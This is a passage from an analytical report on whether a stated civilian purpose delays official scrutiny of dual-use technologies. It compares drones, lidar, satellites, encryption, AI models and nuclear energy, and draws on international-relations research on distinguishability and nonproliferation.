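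Open sales of facial recognition to armies did not make regulators act sooner, which suggests that a civilian label was not the main thing holding them back. The case is an imperfect test, though, because the American and European proposals were mainly about human rights, and Russia has reportedly blocked new Wassenaar entries for some emerging technologies since it invaded Ukraine.

GPS receivers that work above 600 metres per second are the opposite case, a product with a civilian description but few civilian buyers. A company can sell them with the same brochure as receivers that stop working at that speed, but export officials control the faster ones as missile parts and mostly leave the slower ones alone. The difference is that hardly any civilian needs the extra speed. Imaging satellites were also described as civilian and had few operators, and governments licensed them from the start.

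Market size therefore fits these comparisons better than stated purpose does. The two are connected, though, because a product that is useful to civilians attracts the buyers who later make it hard to control. A civilian purpose can thus protect a product indirectly, even if no official takes the stated purpose at face value.

The effect of lobbying is also hard to separate from that of market size, because companies with many customers have the most to lose and the most influence. Lobbying helped loosen the American encryption controls, a change the government announced in September 1999 and put into effect in January 2000. It probably also helped remove biometrics from the European regulation. It explains little about Starlink or American self-driving cars, where no agency had proposed a military restriction for companies to oppose.

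### Same product, different owner or user

Comparing similar products is the best way to test whether a maker's nationality affects scrutiny. Hesai and the American company Ouster both make car lidar, but the Pentagon put Hesai on its list of Chinese military companies and approved an Ouster sensor for its own drones. DJI forbids combat use of its drones and is on the list, whereas Skydio openly supplies the US Army and is not. If a civilian purpose delayed scrutiny, DJI should have drawn less of it than Skydio.

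The Chinese government reversed the pattern by sanctioning Skydio. Even makers of seemingly harmless products can be restricted, as ORF (2024) noted when the Pentagon listed Megvii, whose software is behind popular beauty apps, though Megvii also supplies government surveillance projects. *Export Control as National Security Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the underlying logic as seeking safety from a technology "not by restricting its harmful use but by restricting its users". This describes the Pentagon list well but is too broad for the Wassenaar lists, which mostly go by technical properties.

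Anthropic is the main exception. It is an American company, so nationality can't explain why it faced a measure meant for threats to the supply chain. Unlike its American competitors, it refused to let the Pentagon decide every lawful use.

Who uses a technology matters at least as much as its stated purpose. Ukraine restricted Starlink only once Russian forces were using it too. In 2026 the American command for the Middle East reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to identify targets in Iran, and no American official is known to have restricted that use. In June the Commerce Secretary restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, also a general-purpose system, three days after its release, for fear that foreign military intelligence might use it.

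The evidence is less conclusive when we compare technologies that governments controlled early with those they controlled after battlefield use. Commercial satellites and camera drones both photograph the ground, sellers advertise both for mapping, and an artillery unit can use either. But American licensing of satellites began 78 months before the first documented military use of commercial pictures, and China's drone rules came 107 months after the first use of drones in combat. The stated civilian purposes are too similar to explain this difference of more than 15 years.

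Several other factors could explain why some technologies drew scrutiny sooner than others. Officials can know every satellite operator, but anyone can buy a drone. Governments also used satellite images, encryption and GPS as military tools before these had mass civilian markets. Military origin can't be the whole explanation, because the Pentagon's research agency sponsored self-driving cars from 2004 and no controls followed. Those early vehicles were so crude that there was little to keep from an enemy.

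### Can an outsider tell the uses apart?

Officials and rival governments have less reason to trust a stated purpose when they can't check it. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's civilian use from its military use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses the idea to explain why states can agree to limit some weapons and not others.

Distinguishability can be judged by how different a technology's civilian and military versions look, whether they are developed differently, whether they are deployed differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship's heavy armour and large guns distinguish it from a cargo ship, but a military quadcopter may be the same model that a wedding photographer uses.

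Long-range rockets show how the importance of a stated purpose can change. In 1962 American intelligence analysts noted that Soviet space launches and Soviet missiles used the same boosters and launching facilities. Two years later the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, with inspectors at both missile and space launch sites, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in hardened silos, and the larger space rockets flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. The Americans could now tell missiles from space rockets by their location, so they no longer needed to trust statements about a rocket's purpose.

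By contrast, the American Space Shuttle's declared civilian purpose did not spare it from scrutiny as a possible weapon. During talks in 1978 and 1979 on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans replied that the shuttle would not serve as a weapon "in any respect", but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this.

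Vaynman and Volpe add a second property, integration, which is how widely armies and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspecting a technology with many uses may expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. They use the two properties together to predict what sort of agreement states can reach.

| | Easy to tell civilian from military | Hard to tell civilian from military |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection |
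| Many uses | Warships: agreements that limit or avoid inspection | Drones since 2006, satellites since 1970, motor vehicles: almost no agreements |

They tested this on 24 technologies, some of them split into periods, which gave 29 cases. They rated the support for their theory as strong in 23 cases, moderate in one and neutral in five, though someone else might code a case differently. They also studied treaties between states, which are harder to achieve than an export rule that one government can write alone. They left out components, communications and cryptography, so the theory has been tested on drones and motor vehicles but not on lidar sensors or encryption.

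Within those limits, the theory helps explain why foreign governments often quickly dismissed a civilian label. Chinese military writers called Starlink a threat within three months of its first reported use in combat. American officials moved against Chinese connected cars when hardly any were on American roads. A government can question its own companies and read their contracts, but it has to guess about a rival's companies. If a product looks the same in civilian and military use, a seller can promise that it is civilian whether or not that is true, so a rival government has little reason to believe the promise.

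### Trusting the buyer's word

Kot (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that the country matters as well as the technology. He notes that the United States worries much less about Taiwan's lead in advanced chips than about China's progress. He argues that outsiders find a country's intentions harder to read when its companies answer to the state and its civilian and military industries overlap.

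Kot's best evidence that officials once took a declared civilian purpose seriously is American computer exports. Under a 1996 rule, a civilian buyer in China could import a computer performing up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, but a military buyer needed a licence above 2,000. Buyers who said they were civilians could therefore get a computer three and a half times as powerful without a licence. The preference for civilian buyers lasted for decades. By one estimate that Kot cites, American companies sold China $22.6 billion worth of controlled dual-use technology in 2020, and 97.9% of it went without a licence.

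American officials then lost confidence in the distinction between civilian and military buyers. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entities under American export restrictions for supporting military end use rose from 132 to 712. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China as a whole, whether the buyer was military or civilian.

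This is the clearest sign that a stated purpose can reduce official scrutiny, although the statement came from the buyer, not the maker. It also suggests that the effect depends on relations between the two governments. In the 1980s the United States wanted a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union and sold it torpedoes and artillery-locating radar, so a civilian label hardly mattered. After 2019 rivalry had grown so much that a civilian label no longer helped. Rivalry and suspicion of Chinese companies rose together, and Kot acknowledges that studying a single country can't show which one caused the change. He also cites research finding that civilian and military innovation are even more closely mixed in the United States than in China, so American officials may have been responding to their perceptions of China as much as to a real difference.

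### Too much regulation instead of too little

Officials who can't tell civilian from military use may also restrict too much. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that policymakers who are unsure what AI means for national security may over-regulate to guard against the worst case. They expect limits on publishing research and on researchers' travel, because civilian advances in AI are unusually easy to adapt for military use. They argue this from the nature of the technology and do not test it.

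Some of the eight cases fit the warning. The United States limited strong encryption for ordinary customers until 2000, long after the government knew that banks needed it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter about foreign access to Fable 5 led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone. The proposed American ban on foreign drones with lidar or thermal cameras would also affect rescue teams.

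The effect can spread beyond officials. *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Norwegian universities considering bans on collaboration with researchers from "red-listed" countries, above all China. An acquittal on appeal in a dual-use case made no difference to the administrators, who wanted to keep the authorities away. An institution that fears punishment has good reason to go further than the law requires, whatever the research's stated purpose.

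Uncertainty alone doesn't predict whether officials will do too little or too much. The American government left small drones below its export limits but shut foreigners out of an AI model, Fable 5, within days. It could restrict Fable 5 with a single letter to the model's only maker, whereas a rule on drones would have had to cover a market of millions that a Chinese company dominated.

### Nuclear energy as an outside check

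Nuclear power is a useful comparison because its makers and buyers have declared peaceful purposes for 70 years, and officials have never taken those declarations on trust. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In 1955 a senior American official wrote that many countries with atomic energy ambitions could produce large quantities of material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes".

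Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their facilities, but kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. A declaration of peaceful use starts the scrutiny, because inspectors use it to find the sites they need to check. According to Vaynman and Volpe, states accepted inspection because nuclear sites are isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors sent by the Soviets would steal industrial secrets, but not that they would expose wider military weaknesses. An inspector with access to any drone factory or AI data centre would learn far more about a country's economy and armed forces.

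Civilian programmes also attract the attention of intelligence agencies. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, notes that these programmes involve foreign suppliers and visible reactors, which agencies can watch. In the 1970s, sellers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan justified the deals by citing energy needs. The United States at least partly blocked each deal or obtained stronger safeguards.

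The absence of a civilian programme misled officials more than once. In 1983 the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq, partly because it assumed that Iraq would need a large power reactor first. Iraq went on to acquire enrichment technology largely in secret. North Korea began building its plutonium reactor in 1980. American analysts spotted it in 1982 but were not convinced until 1989 that the country was seeking weapons. That nine-year lag from the start of construction was about as long as the one for consumer drones, even though North Korea had no nuclear power programme that could have disguised the reactor's purpose.

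A peaceful label still gives a government that wants a bomb a legal argument for buying sensitive equipment, and Miller names Iran as the most recent to use it. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2009 that the United States and the IAEA did not systematically limit technical help to countries that raised proliferation concerns. Rival governments have been harder to reassure. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that many of the nuclear programmes that governments attacked or considered attacking were officially peaceful and under IAEA inspection.

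### Did peaceful help lead to weapons?

Whether civilian nuclear assistance led to weapons programmes is a separate and disputed question. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes, even when the help was only training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical assistance and, according to Miller, found a similar link for help with the nuclear fuel cycle.

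Fuhrmann's article led to a published exchange with four other scholars, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Hymans (2011) argued nearly the opposite of Fuhrmann, that international cooperation on civil nuclear energy may often make it harder for a developing country to build weapons.

Miller looked at power reactors instead of agreements. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, his data record whether the country had a power reactor running or under construction and whether it began a weapons programme. Through 2009, he counted 28 countries with nuclear energy programmes that never pursued weapons. Of the 17 countries that did pursue weapons, seven had no energy programme at the time, five started one only after pursuing weapons, and five started one first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Only Argentina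 had a power reactor running before it began pursuing weapons.

Miller concludes that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled "Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists" In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* objects that countries with a reactor running or under construction were more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme in any given year. Both can be true, because there have been so few weapons programmes that chance alone could produce a doubling, and "not significant" means only that the data can't rule this out.

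The numbers are also sensitive to individual countries. Miller calls the coding of Iran questionable, because work on its reactor had stopped during the war in which it began its weapons programme, and scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. Excluding both reduces the five countries to three and the risk from double to roughly 1.2 times. But with so few countries, failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that reactors are harmless.

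The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because agreements and energy programmes are different measures. A country can receive training and a research reactor without ever building a power station. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for peaceful help. Weapons work can come first, as it did in the five countries that started on power reactors later.

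These scholars all ask whether civilian technology made weapons more likely, but none measures how quickly foreign officials noticed. The nuclear record does show that a declared peaceful purpose can coexist with close official scrutiny for decades, provided the sites are few and governments fear the weapon from the start. Drones and AI models meet neither condition very well, although only a few companies train the most advanced AI models.

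### How far the evidence goes

Eight cases are very few, and they are not independent. The war in Ukraine shaped both the drone and the Starlink cases, a single American law put DJI and Hesai on the same list, and most of the officials in the table worked for one government.

The cases are also well known because they became controversial. A civilian product that an army has used for years unnoticed by officials would be the best evidence that civilian labels delay scrutiny, but it is the least likely to have a court record or newspaper coverage. The comparison also leaves out products that officials restricted quietly and early, which would be evidence against a delay. It is hard to guess which group is larger.

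Many of the dates can be disputed. Starlink's two lags differ by more than three years because only one counts product testing as military use. Anthropic's lag falls from 16 months to about minus one if the White House's October 2024 limits on agencies' own use of AI count as the first scrutiny. For satellite imagery, counting from the first American spy pictures in 1960 changes the lag from minus 78 months to plus 24 years. Armies and regulators also keep some records secret, so newly released documents could change any of these dates.

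The pairs of similar products avoid some of these problems, because an error in dating the technology affects both members of a pair. But the members of each pair differ in more than one way. Skydio is American and also smaller than DJI, and Hesai had taken part in Chinese government research.

Evidence about officials' own thinking would help most, but there seems to be no survey or experiment in which export or licensing officials judged the same product under different stated purposes. In the closest study, Schwartz and colleagues interviewed engineers and researchers instead. An experiment on officials would be fairly simple. Researchers could give licensing officers the same technical file on a drone, attach a farming brochure to half the copies, and count how many officers in each group asked about military buyers.
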